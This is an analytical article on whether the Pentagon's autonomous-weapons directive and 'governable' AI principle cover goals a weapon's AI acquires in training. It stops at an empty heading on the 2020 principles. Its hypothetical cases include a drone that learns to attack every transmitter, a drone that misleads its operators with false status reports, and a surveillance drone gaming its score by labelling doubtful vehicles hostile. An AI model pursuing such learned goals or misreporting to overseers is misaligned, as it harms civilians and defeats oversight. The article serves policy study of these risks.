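# The Pentagon's "governable" AI principle and its rules against unintended engagements: do they cover goals an AI system acquires in training?

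## The two Pentagon texts and the ways an AI system can go wrong

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) wrote the two documents that set the basic rules for artificial intelligence in American weapons. DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", governs weapons that can carry out some or all of an attack without a person guiding them. The department's AI Ethical Principles cover any military use of AI in five brief paragraphs. The last paragraph, headed "Governable", deals with systems that behave in ways nobody intended.

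Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a rewritten version in January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds every part of the department and applies from a weapon's design through to its use in combat. Its purpose is to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or software that is not part of a weapon system. It also does not ban autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research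 Service notes that a number of news reports have claimed that it does.

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the AI Ethical Principles in February 2020 on the recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the governable principle, the department must build AI that does its intended job. The department must also be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". If a deployed system shows "unintended behavior", the department must have a way to disengage or deactivate it.

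The principles cover non-combat work as well as combat, so an AI planning assistant with no weapon attached falls under the governable principle but not the directive. That scope is broad, since Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report still treats the principles as current policy.

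For three years, nobody had spelled out how the two texts fitted together. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and his annotated copy of the new one, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), identifies this as one of the things the rewrite had to sort out. Paragraph 1.2.f now reprints all five principles and requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with them. This makes the governable principle part of the weapons rules. Two Pentagon offices must also turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements", because a test engineer can measure very little in a phrase like "avoid unintended consequences".

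Both texts are internal policy, so the department can rewrite them without a vote in Congress, though it must tell Congress when it changes the directive. In June 2026, the president ordered another update within 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but no new version appears to be public as of early December. The deputy secretary can also waive the directive's high-level approvals in cases of "urgent military need", though not its testing requirements. Scharre calls this an escape clause and says it became slightly easier to use in 2023, since any one of four officials can now ask for the waiver alone.

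### Who picks the target

The department classifies weapons by what a human operator still has to do. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably fits this definition, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in the online law and security journal Just Security.

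Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means they choose and attack targets themselves but are designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Scharre gives the example of Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships, which has several modes with different amounts of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The Switchblade 600, a small drone that destroys itself in the attack, is an example. A person flies it and picks the target, and the drone can then chase that target even if the radio link drops.

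The same hardware can fall into different categories depending on how it is operated. Anduril, a US defense company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator who watches and can intervene, which would make them operator-supervised. But Just Security reports that in practice the operator must approve each attack, so the military appears to use them as semi-autonomous weapons.

The categories depend on the human role, so they don't show how a weapon's software was made, which is what matters for the question of goals acquired in training. A fully autonomous weapon can run on rules that engineers wrote by hand, and a semi-autonomous missile can carry a neural network.

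### Checks before a weapon enters service

All of these weapons must go through verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. A weapon can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a drone recognizes a certain radar within ten seconds, as its specification requires, but can't tell a working radar from a scrapped one. If its crews need it to do that and the specification omits it, the drone passes verification but fails validation.

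Test and evaluation is the broader process of trying out a system and judging the results, first during development and then under realistic operating conditions. The Department of Defense requires it to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Changes made after the main operational trials also need testing. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that could change a system enough to require new tests.

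Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development starts. It needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At the development stage, the reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, that attacks will stay within the intended time and area, and that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, they also need a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it starts doing something unintended.

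Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects rather than people. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. All of these weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests.

### Programmed systems and trained systems

In a programmed system, engineers write the rules. For example, they might program it to treat a signal as an enemy radar if the signal lies in a given frequency band and its pulses match an entry in a library. Even if the rule is bad, somebody chose it, and after a mistaken attack an investigator can find the line of code responsible.

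A trained system comes about differently. Engineers set up a neural network, which is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, and give it a stock of practice situations together with a way of scoring its performance. A training algorithm then nudges the numbers, over and over, in whatever direction raises the score. In symbols, it looks for a setting θ of the numbers that makes the average score

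(1/n) × [R(θ, s₁) + R(θ, s₂) + … + R(θ, sₙ)]

as high as possible, where s₁ to sₙ are the practice situations and R is the score. What the engineers had in mind enters this expression only through R and through their choice of situations. Two settings that earn the same average are equally good by this measure, even if they would lead to opposite actions in a situation that never came up in practice.

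Training tends to favor some solutions over others, and trained systems often handle new situations well. But engineers cannot simply read the numbers that training produces and see which rule the system has learned. They mostly find out by watching what it does. Scharre notes that systems built with deep learning, the kind of training that produces today's large neural networks, are often hard to see into or explain. He dates the rise of deep learning to 2012, the year of the original directive.

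### Four causes of a wrong attack

An uncrewed aircraft sent to search a stretch of coast for enemy air-defense radars and destroy them could attack something else for at least four distinct reasons.

The simplest failure is a malfunction, in which part of the system doesn't work as its makers designed it to. For example, a memory chip might fail and corrupt the stored map, so the aircraft flies out of its search area and bombs a warehouse. A coding mistake could produce the same result.

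In a case of operator error, a person makes a mistake while using a machine that works correctly. For example, the operator enters the wrong map coordinates, so the search area includes an allied port and the aircraft operates there as designed.

An unforeseen interaction with the environment can cause a failure even when no part is broken and no operator is careless. For example, local fishing boats might fit a new navigation radar whose pulses resemble those of the enemy's radar. The aircraft would match the signal, as designed, and attack a trawler. It would still be pursuing the intended aim, but acting on wrong information.

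The last story involves an emergent goal, meaning an aim that a system acquired in training, that differs from the intended one, and that it pursues competently. Suppose engineers trained the aircraft in a simulator and gave it points whenever a transmitter in the search area went silent. Every transmitter in the simulator belonged to the enemy, so "destroy enemy radars" and "silence every transmitter" earned identical scores, and training happened to settle on the second. Over the real coast, the aircraft picks up a civilian harbor radar. Its software correctly labels the signal as civilian, but the aircraft still plans a route around the defenses, waits for a clear approach and destroys the radar. Better information would have saved the trawler but not the harbor radar, which the aircraft had already identified correctly.

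Enemy action makes up much of the directive's list of causes of failure, and it can cause failure in any of these ways. Jamming can make equipment fail, a decoy changes the environment, and an enemy could in principle give the system a goal by tampering with its training data.

"Goal" is a loose word here, and for some systems it adds nothing. If a network only sorts images into "tank" and "truck", we can describe its errors without mentioning goals. The word becomes useful when a system chooses among different means over many steps and finds another way when something blocks the first. It is unclear whether any American weapon has such software. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the department is not publicly known to use the most advanced commercial AI models inside autonomous weapons. But the uses of AI that GAO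 examined elsewhere in the department include agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and the governable principle already applies to those.

### Emergent behavior is something else

The directive's phrase about emergent behavior does not necessarily cover emergent goals. Emergent behavior is any behavior of a whole system that its designers did not foresee from its parts, whatever the cause. An emergent goal is one possible cause of such behavior.

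Emergent behavior can occur without learning. For example, two of the radar-hunting aircraft could instead run on hand-written rules. Each steers away from the other to avoid a collision, and each heads for the nearest radar that the other has not claimed. Both rules are sensible, but together they might push one aircraft outside the search area, where it finds something to attack. Neither aircraft has acquired a goal of its own, and an engineer could fix the problem by rewriting a rule.

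An emergent goal can go through a whole test campaign without producing any unexpected behavior. If enemy radars are the only transmitters on the test range, an aircraft whose goal is to silence every transmitter performs perfectly. It shows emergent behavior only when it meets the harbor radar. Testers looking for unexpected behavior would find the problem earlier only if one of their trials happened to include a transmitter that wasn't an enemy radar.

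The Department of Defense's list of causes of failure includes human error, malfunctions, "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" and a long series of enemy actions. The list is expressly open-ended, but it does not mention goals acquired in training. It is therefore unclear whether the directive and the governable principle cover such goals or only the kinds of causes listed. What the texts cover as written may also differ from what testers and reviewers actually check.

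## What the wording of the directive and the principle covers

Two entries in the directive's glossary largely decide whether its rules cover a goal that a weapon acquired in training. Under the entry for unintended engagements, an attack is unintended if commanders or operators did not mean the weapon to attack that target, and the reason it did so doesn't matter. Collateral damage counts only when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If an aircraft destroys a civilian harbor radar that its commander wanted left alone, the engagement is unintended whether a memory chip failed or the aircraft learned in training to attack every transmitter.

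An unintended engagement requires the weapon to use force, though. A learned goal might lead the aircraft to send its operator misleading status reports, or to pass over an enemy radar and save its warhead for a busier transmitter farther along the coast. Neither is an unintended engagement until the aircraft attacks the wrong target.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, thinks the definition is too narrow. The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the 2023 version covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the rules now guard against a weapon that targets civilians but not against one that harms them by wrecking civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official who briefed civil society groups anonymously in January 2023 replied that the drafters had meant to broaden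 the term to cover anything a weapon targeted contrary to its design.

That doesn't fully answer the objection, which is about damage to things nobody targeted. The clause on collateral damage addresses more of it, but only where the damage exceeds what the commander accepts and the law allows. The change makes little difference for a learned goal like the one in the radar example, because an aircraft that hunts transmitters uses force directly against the transmitters it destroys.

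### What counts as a failure

The glossary entry for "failure" is harder to apply. The department defines it as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The first definition suits a machine that worked and then stopped, but not an aircraft that learned the wrong goal, because it never had the intended function to lose. The second comes closer, but a strict reader could object that the aircraft is able to leave the harbor radar alone. The aircraft also does what its scoring rewarded, so it arguably performs "as designed", though not as intended.

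This objection doesn't hold, because the department's list of causes of failure includes decoys and human error. A missile that hits a well-made decoy may be working as its engineers designed it, but the department still treats that as a failure because the missile didn't do what people wanted. The same reasoning covers an aircraft that competently pursues the wrong goal.

A few items on the list come close to naming a learned goal. "Software coding errors" are mistakes in the program, but the code that trained the aircraft may have worked correctly with a badly chosen score. "Unanticipated situations on the battlefield" would fit if nobody knew about the harbor, but the commander may have had it marked on a map. Enemy infiltration of the supply chain would probably cover an enemy who tampered with the training data to plant a goal. The list therefore covers goals planted by an enemy more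 clearly than goals that arose by accident, though it doesn't exclude accidental goals because it is open-ended.

The department also accepts that some failures will happen. Under the same definition, minimizing failure means bringing the "probability and consequences" of unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels" without giving up the mission. It does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. Scharre reads the definition this way too. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, likewise treats some accidents as inevitable. Human Rights Watch replies that never firing may be the right answer for a weapon that targets people or works without meaningful human control.

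The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Learned goals make it hard to choose a single threshold, as a calculation shows. Suppose each of 100 aircraft has an independent 1% chance of a mechanical fault that makes it attack the wrong thing. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

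Now suppose the hardware is perfect, but there is a 1% chance that training gave the aircraft's shared software a wrong goal, in which case all 100 attack the wrong thing. The expected number of wrongful attacks is still one, but there is now a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a hundred. The phrase "probability and consequences" can cover both the 1% chance and the hundred attacks, but an average failure rate would be the same as in the previous case. Flying more copies under the same conditions wouldn't reveal much, because they would all have the same goal.

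The standard of proof is loose as well. Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated and that failures will be rare enough. Human Rights Watch counts six uses of this phrase in the 2023 text and none in the original, and considers it weaker than the old word "ensure". Scharre agrees that it is softer. Horowitz defends the directive's standards in general, arguing that developers have to show that an autonomous weapon works and is lawful, as they would for any weapon. The softer phrase may also be more accurate, since a finite number of trials can't guarantee that a trained system has no unwanted goal. But the department doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient.

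### One strike with four possible causes

We can see how the individual clauses work by comparing versions of a wrongful strike that differ only in cause. In each version, a commander sends the radar-hunting aircraft to destroy enemy radars along a 40-kilometer stretch of coast within two hours. Half an hour later, the aircraft destroys a civilian harbor radar inside that stretch. The table lists the measures in the directive that apply most directly to each version.

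| Cause of the strike | Before the aircraft enters service | During the strike | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction: a memory fault corrupts the library of enemy signals | Hardware and software verification; safety design | Feedback on system status, if the fault shows up there | Data collection; tests of any change to the system |
| Operator error: someone loads an old library that lists the harbor radar as hostile | Operator training; a clear interface | Deactivation, if the operator notices and can still reach the aircraft | Review of training and procedures |
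| Unforeseen environment: the harbor's new radar resembles an enemy one | Realistic trials; analysis of emergent behavior | Deactivation, under the same conditions | Monitoring for changes in the environment; reprogramming |
| Emergent goal: the aircraft labels the radar civilian and attacks it anyway | Audit of data sources; review of targeting logic; analysis of emergent behavior | Deactivation, or an automatic limit against civilian targets if engineers built one in | Reprogramming, which here means retraining |

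All four strikes are unintended engagements. In the first three, the aircraft attacks because it mistakes the harbor radar for an enemy radar. In the emergent-goal case, it labels the radar correctly but attacks it anyway.

If the aircraft needs senior review, the reviewers must verify before development that its "target selection and engagement logic", together with the way commanders plan to use it, accounts for risks to things that are not targets. Scharre calls this an important addition because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong target. But reviewers can't read that logic directly in a trained aircraft, so they have to rely mostly on tests.

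The department also requires that relevant staff be able to inspect, audit and understand a weapon's technology and the data behind it. An audit could reveal the emergent goal before anyone flies the aircraft. An auditor who examined the simulator would find no civilian transmitters in it and could work out which goals the training had not distinguished. But the directive does not instruct auditors to check for this, so the auditor would have to think of it.

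The rules for testing AI are less likely to help. Testers must show that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". If the requirements list the enemy radars to destroy but not the civilian radars to spare, an aircraft with the wrong goal can meet every requirement.

When engineers change the software after the main trials, testers must also identify any new "operating states". The department defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which suits software with named modes such as search, track and attack. An aircraft that silences every transmitter can go through the same modes in the same order as one with the intended goal, even when its target is the wrong radar.

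Once the aircraft is flying, the clearest automatic limits are on time and place. The weapon must complete its attack within the period and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Scharre concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons without bounds on both. If the limits work, they limit the harm from any of the four causes, but they don't protect the harbor radar, which is inside the area.

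The same clause covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and a commander could make sparing civilian transmitters one of them. If engineers turned this into a hand-written rule that blocks attacks on anything the aircraft has labeled civilian, the rule would prevent the strike that comes from an emergent goal, but not the first three strikes, because the label is wrong in each of them.

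A wrong goal that is hard to find in tests may be fairly easy to block in flight if a separate part of the software produces the labels and the learned goal can't influence them. But if a single network goes straight from sensor data to an attack, there is no label to check.

The duties that apply after fielding also cover some causes better than others. Reviewers must verify that a regime is in place to monitor changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". Those changes include the harbor's new radar but not the emergent goal, which the aircraft already had when training ended. Monitors might still notice that a coast with civilian transmitters differs from the test range.

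The clause on reprogramming is wider. Engineers must be able to correct "any unintended system behaviors" found in service, including behavior that stems from a learned goal. But they first have to find the right cause. If they assume that the aircraft mistook the harbor radar for an enemy one, they may improve the harbor radar's description in the signal library. That won't correct the behavior, because the aircraft had already labeled the radar correctly. Retraining the aircraft with civilian transmitters in the simulator is a more suitable fix, though it can create new faults.

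### A broad and a narrow reading

On a broad reading of these clauses, the directive covers a learned goal as it does any other possible cause of unintended engagements. The best evidence is the sentence about acceptable levels, where the department equates minimizing failure with reducing unintended engagements. The duty therefore covers unintended engagements whatever their cause, and the listed causes are only examples. The governable principle also supports this reading because it refers to "unintended consequences" and "unintended behavior" without mentioning causes.

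The directive must cover learned goals, because reviewers have to verify that the design deals with risks to non-targets in a way "consistent with commander and operator intent". If learned goals lay outside the directive, the department could field the aircraft without breaking the directive's rules even after testers discovered that it hunts every transmitter.

On a narrow reading, the directive covers only faults that its specified measures can find. Most of these measures address a cause on the list. Cyber tests and anti-tamper devices address hacking and interference, while clear interfaces and operator training address human error. The armed services must use AI that holds up "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing" (spoofing means feeding a system false signals). After software changes, testers check that critical safety features still work as well as before.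 A program office could do all of this without checking what goal the system had learned.

Comments by Horowitz, who helped rewrite the directive, lend the narrow reading some support. He describes the requirements as a collection of those that all weapons already have to meet, and the senior review as a "simple checklist". He also told reporters in January 2023 that the update was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. He was trying to reassure the armed services that the rules are not very burdensome. Still, a collection of existing rules for all weapons is unlikely to include a check for a problem that arises only in trained systems.

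In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Lauren Kahn (2023) gives more weight to what is new. She points out that the 2023 version separates AI from autonomy and adds requirements for systems that use AI, including the ethical principles and tests of whether engineers can reprogram the algorithms. But the reprogramming tests mainly help after someone has noticed bad behavior.

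The narrow reading is therefore wrong about what the department may field, but more accurate about what the department has told engineers to look for. The main exceptions are the clauses on emergent behavior and auditable data, either of which could lead a careful tester to a learned goal. A defender of the directive might add that safety rules often set the result and leave the method to engineers. Scharre makes a similar point about the 2023 text's flexible wording on software tests, which he considers important because the technology changes so fast. But flexible methods help only if somebody is looking for the problem, and the directive gives nobody the specific job of finding out what goal a trained weapon has acquired.

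### Weapons that nobody can call back

The governable principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior, and the directive applies this principle to AI in weapons. But the directive permits weapons that no operator can stop after launch. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system covers weapons with or without operator supervision.

Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile in a battle where communications have failed. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile. The missile then switches on its seeker, searches for a target with a computer vision algorithm and steers toward what it finds. He writes, "There is no ability to overrule the missile after launch". In his view, the people involved have already exercised the human judgment that the directive requires, just as people do when they fire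 today's AIM-120 missile.

The missile might comply with the principle without any radio link if it aborts when it leaves its target area, because the principle's grammar leaves open whether the department or the AI must have the ability to disengage. This approach works for limits that a clock or a navigation receiver can check, but it works poorly for a learned goal, because the missile's own measure of success would give it no signal to stop. Engineers would have to add an independent check, like the rule that blocks attacks on anything labeled civilian.

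Alternatively, "deployed systems" could mean a type of weapon rather than a single missile. The department would then satisfy the principle if it could ground the remaining missiles after one went wrong. Grounding them would help if every copy shared the same bad goal, but it would not stop the missile already in flight. The principle also applies only to systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", and a missile with a learned goal may first demonstrate it through a wrongful strike.

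Horowitz argues that the phrase human "in the loop" implies constant oversight that even conventional weapons lack. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, for example, but a shell also can't choose a different target. How much the lack of constant oversight matters depends on how long a weapon operates and what it might encounter. A missile that flies for one minute through airspace containing only enemy jets has far fewer chances to act on a wrong goal than an aircraft that searches a busy coast for two hours. The limits on time and area help, but neither the directive nor the principle sets a duration beyond which an operator must be able to intervene.

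The problem is smaller for operator-supervised weapons, because their operators must be able to step in even "in the event of a weapon system failure". The operator still has to recognize the problem in time, perhaps from far away. Scharre notes that supervised defensive weapons can now skip senior review even when nobody is close enough to shut them down by hand.

Human Rights Watch also objects that the 2023 text drops several references to "control", including one to failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The organization prefers "control" to "judgment" because control covers both a mental decision and the physical act of carrying it out. The Pentagon official replied that the drafters removed the word for technical accuracy, and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment.

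The deleted phrase was about outsiders taking over a weapon, so it never covered a weapon that follows its own learned goal. The preference for "judgment" has a larger effect because people can exercise judgment entirely before launch, while a learned goal may not become apparent until afterwards. The department doesn't define the "appropriate levels" of judgment it requires. Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described this vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

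### Software that falls outside the directive

The directive's scope is narrower than the governable principle's. The Department of Defense excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones and software outside weapon systems from the directive. It also excludes unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, but these don't choose anything, so learned goals aren't an issue for them. Human Rights Watch adds that the directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

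The exclusion of cyber capabilities matters for learned goals because an AI agent that breaks into enemy networks may take many steps and try another route when one fails, so it makes sense to describe it as having goals. Unarmed platforms can also cause harm. Suppose engineers trained a surveillance drone with a score that rose with every vehicle it reported as hostile. The drone might learn to report doubtful vehicles as hostile, and an artillery crew that trusted its reports might shell a school bus. The directive's tests for emergent behavior don't apply to the drone because it has no weapon.

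Software that helps people choose targets is a borderline case. The department's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that use autonomy to point out possible targets to an operator or to rank selected targets, so it covers targeting software inside a weapon system. But if the same program ran on a headquarters server and passed targets to many weapons, it might not belong to any weapon system.

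Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want to close this gap. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, they argue that targeting software should count as a weapon system in its own right. They point out that the department's definition of an autonomous weapon system doesn't depend on physical form, yet people still apply it to drones and munitions rather than to the software behind them. That software can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and decide when to strike.

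Bondar and Mande therefore propose a definition that covers any "agent" that can select and engage targets, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. They also cite the June 2026 presidential memorandum, in which the White House requires AI across the national security agencies to be controllable. In their view, that requirement makes little sense if the directive covers only the munition.

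Their main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made a formal program in March 2026. The military uses it for intelligence and targeting, but Bondar and Mande write that it can't yet plan missions and coordinate thousands of drones. They concede that targeting software doesn't yet work without a human operator, but predict that it "will soon do so". Their argument is therefore partly about systems the American military doesn't have now.

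CSIS's proposal would extend the directive to any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read loosely, that phrase might include software that summarizes intelligence or allocates fuel, and senior reviewers could then face far more systems than they can examine properly. The change would apply the existing clauses, with their gaps, to more software, but it would not add a new check for learned goals. It would still be an improvement, because the directive's rules on auditable data and emergent behavior would then cover AI that plans and acts in several steps.

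Noah Tan raises a related objection in Just Security. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI agents that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps alongside human staff. Tan finds it unclear where such agents fit among the department's categories, and wants the update to the directive to settle this.

Tan also objects that the directive doesn't make clear how narrowly the "specific target group" for a semi-autonomous weapon must be defined. In his example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

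Scharre and Horowitz, who helped shape the directive, had already dealt with parts of this problem. Scharre considers the new definition of a specific target group the most important clarification in the 2023 text. The definition rules out general classes, such as every tank of a certain model, but it doesn't resolve the case of the scattered tanks. In his 2025 article, Horowitz stressed that the commander who authorizes an autonomous mission remains accountable for it. That helps to decide whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't establish what the commander intended. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether an attack on a scattered tank was an unintended engagement or a sign of a wrong goal.

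Intent also decides which weapons get the closest scrutiny. Just Security's description of the Altius drones suggests that policy alone can make a weapon semi-autonomous. Such a weapon is exempt from senior review as long as it has no mode in which people intend it to act autonomously. Suppose a missile learns in training to abandon its operator's chosen target whenever it detects a stronger signal nearby. It can now select and engage targets by itself, so it meets the department's definition of an autonomous weapon system. But it would still qualify for the exemption, because nobody intended it to act autonomously.

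## What earlier versions and the 2026 presidential order show

The 2012 version of the directive dealt with part of this problem more directly. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a missile carried by a drone, to be designed so that they would not attack any target an authorized operator hadn't already selected if the radio link weakened or failed. The rule applied to what the weapon did, regardless of what its makers intended. A missile that had learned to chase stronger signals would have broken it, at least after the link went down. The Department of Defense left the rule out of the 2023 version, where the exemption depends on whether people intend the weapon to have an autonomous mode.

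Edits like this are fairly weak evidence of what the drafters had in mind. Officials cut words for many reasons, including tidiness, and rarely explain each cut. The evidence is stronger when they add a sentence to a definition and leave the rest alone, because they have probably read the rest.

### Two versions of the directive

Officials had to reissue Carter's 2012 directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would expire in November 2022. In May 2017, the Department of Defense amended it, called the changes administrative and dropped the expiry date. The testing rules stayed the same, so the versions to compare are those from 2012 and 2023.

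The 2012 version never mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. The 2023 version mentions AI often, but it uses the word "training" only about soldiers and test staff.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent behavior | Testers analyze behavior that results from complex operational environments | Testers analyze emergent behavior, whatever its cause |
| Causes of failure | Open-ended list, from human error to surprises on the battlefield | Almost the same list |
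| Whose intent makes an engagement unintended | Operators | Commanders or operators |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Loss of control | Eleven mentions, eight of which name no outside party | No mention; several clauses cover interference by "unauthorized parties" instead |
| Unintended behavior other than attacks | No mention | Engineers must be able to correct it quickly |

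For learned goals, the most important change is to the wording on emergent behavior. The 2012 version required testers to analyze emergent behavior "resulting from the effects of complex operational environments" on the weapon. This wording places the cause outside the machine, which fits the example of the fishing boats whose new radar confuses the aircraft. It fits a learned goal poorly, because the aircraft acquired its goal in a simulator, before it had met any operational environment, and the real coast only revealed it.

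The wording would have led a tester in 2012 to look for complicated surroundings, such as bad weather, heavy traffic or jamming. This holds even though the tester could have argued that the strike on the harbor radar does result from the environment, since it wouldn't have happened on a coast without a harbor. The harbor is a simple case, and a single civilian transmitter on an otherwise empty coast would be enough to expose the wrong goal. If every transmitter on a test range belonged to the enemy, testing there would miss the wrong goal, however crowded and confusing the range was.

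Since 2023, the clause has not specified a cause, so testers can't exclude a behavior on the ground that it came from training. The clause is now wider but offers less guidance, because the drafters removed a hint about where to look and didn't replace it. It is hard to tell whether they meant to widen it. They added two rules about testing AI next to the clause, so they were thinking about AI when they edited that section. But those rules concern robustness and fast reprogramming, and the drafters may have just wanted a shorter sentence.

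The entry on failure suggests the opposite. When the drafters revised it in 2023, they added the sentence about acceptable levels of risk but kept the 2012 list of causes almost word for word, changing little more than "human-machine interaction failures" to "faulty human-machine interaction". Although deep learning had transformed AI in the intervening decade, they didn't add a badly chosen score, unrepresentative training data or any other cause specific to systems that learn. Perhaps they thought that an open-ended list already covered such causes. But the list also names jamming, spoofing and decoys, which "enemy countermeasures" would have covered anyway. The drafters listed the causes that worried them, and they didn't include goals acquired in training.

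The phrase that Human Rights Watch singled out, "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", appears only three times in the 2012 version. In the other eight places, the department wrote just "loss of control of the system". Taken alone, those words could describe a weapon that stops following its operators for any reason, including a goal it had learned.

They were probably shorthand, since the section on testing, for instance, refers back to a paragraph that contains the longer phrase. The 2023 drafters settled the matter. Reviewers must now match the standard of testing to the potential consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", where the earlier text said "loss of control of the system". In the same rewrite, the drafters lifted a restriction on the causes of emergent behavior and removed the words that came closest to describing a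 weapon that escapes its owners' control without enemy interference.

Most of the smaller changes in the 2023 version help. Adding commanders to the definition of an unintended engagement makes sense for autonomous weapons, because an operator who launches one may have no particular target in mind, while the commander has at least described the mission. The 2023 version also adds a limit on area. Under the 2012 rules, an aircraft that finished within its two hours could have strayed down the coast and still met the only explicit limit on its attack, the time limit. The 2012 version applied the word "unintended" only to engagements. The 2023 version also covers "unintended system behaviors", a phrase that resembles the wording of the governable principle and can include a misleading status report as well as a wrongful strike.

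Another new clause covers weapons that change after approval. A modified weapon needs a new review if its "system algorithms" or intended targets differ so much that they fall outside what the senior reviewers approved. It isn't clear how this applies to retraining. Retraining a neural network on new data changes its weights and may give it a new goal, but it can leave the program that runs the network and the weapon's official purpose unchanged. A program office could reasonably conclude that the algorithm hadn't changed, and a reviewer could reasonably disagree.

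The people involved in the revision did not think they were changing much. Horowitz said in a May 2022 interview with Breaking Defense that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wanted far more, agreed that the new version did not radically change the policy. The 2023 wording covers learned goals more easily than the 2012 wording did, but this looks like a side effect of covering AI in general. The drafting history therefore gives the broad reading of the directive only modest support.

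### The board's draft of the governable principle

The Defense Innovation Board proposed the governable principle in October 2019, a few months before Esper adopted it. The board wanted AI systems that could detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption", and "human or automated" disengagement of systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Esper's version replaces "unintended harm or disruption" with "unintended consequences" and doesn't mention automatic disengagement or escalation.

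"Consequences" is a broader term than "harm", and the difference matters when a goal first appears in harmless behavior. When the surveillance drone learned to report doubtful vehicles as hostile, its first false reports might have done no harm because nobody acted on them. The board's wording would have let the department wait until the reports caused harm, while Esper's covers them from the start as unintended consequences. However, harm is easier to count than consequences, so the board's version would have been easier to turn into a test.

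Dropping "human or automated" made the principle less clear. The board's wording plainly allowed a weapon to stop itself, the only kind of disengagement possible for a missile that nobody can reach after launch. Esper's wording allows this too, but only implicitly. The board had also described the abilities of AI systems, while Esper's version makes the department the subject of the sentence, which created doubt about whether the department or the machine must be able to disengage.

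The word "escalatory" weakly suggests that the board was worried about machines that react to each other, or to an enemy, faster than people can follow, and so turn an incident into a battle. That can happen between two systems even when both are doing exactly what their designers wanted. But the board added "or other", so its draft would have covered a learned goal too, and deleting "escalatory" did not narrow the principle.

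Other governments adopted language close to Esper's. NATO's principles for military AI, from October 2021, call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. So does the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration presents both abilities as safeguards against failures, which raises the same question of whether a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal has failed.

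### Whether the 2020 principles survived January 2026

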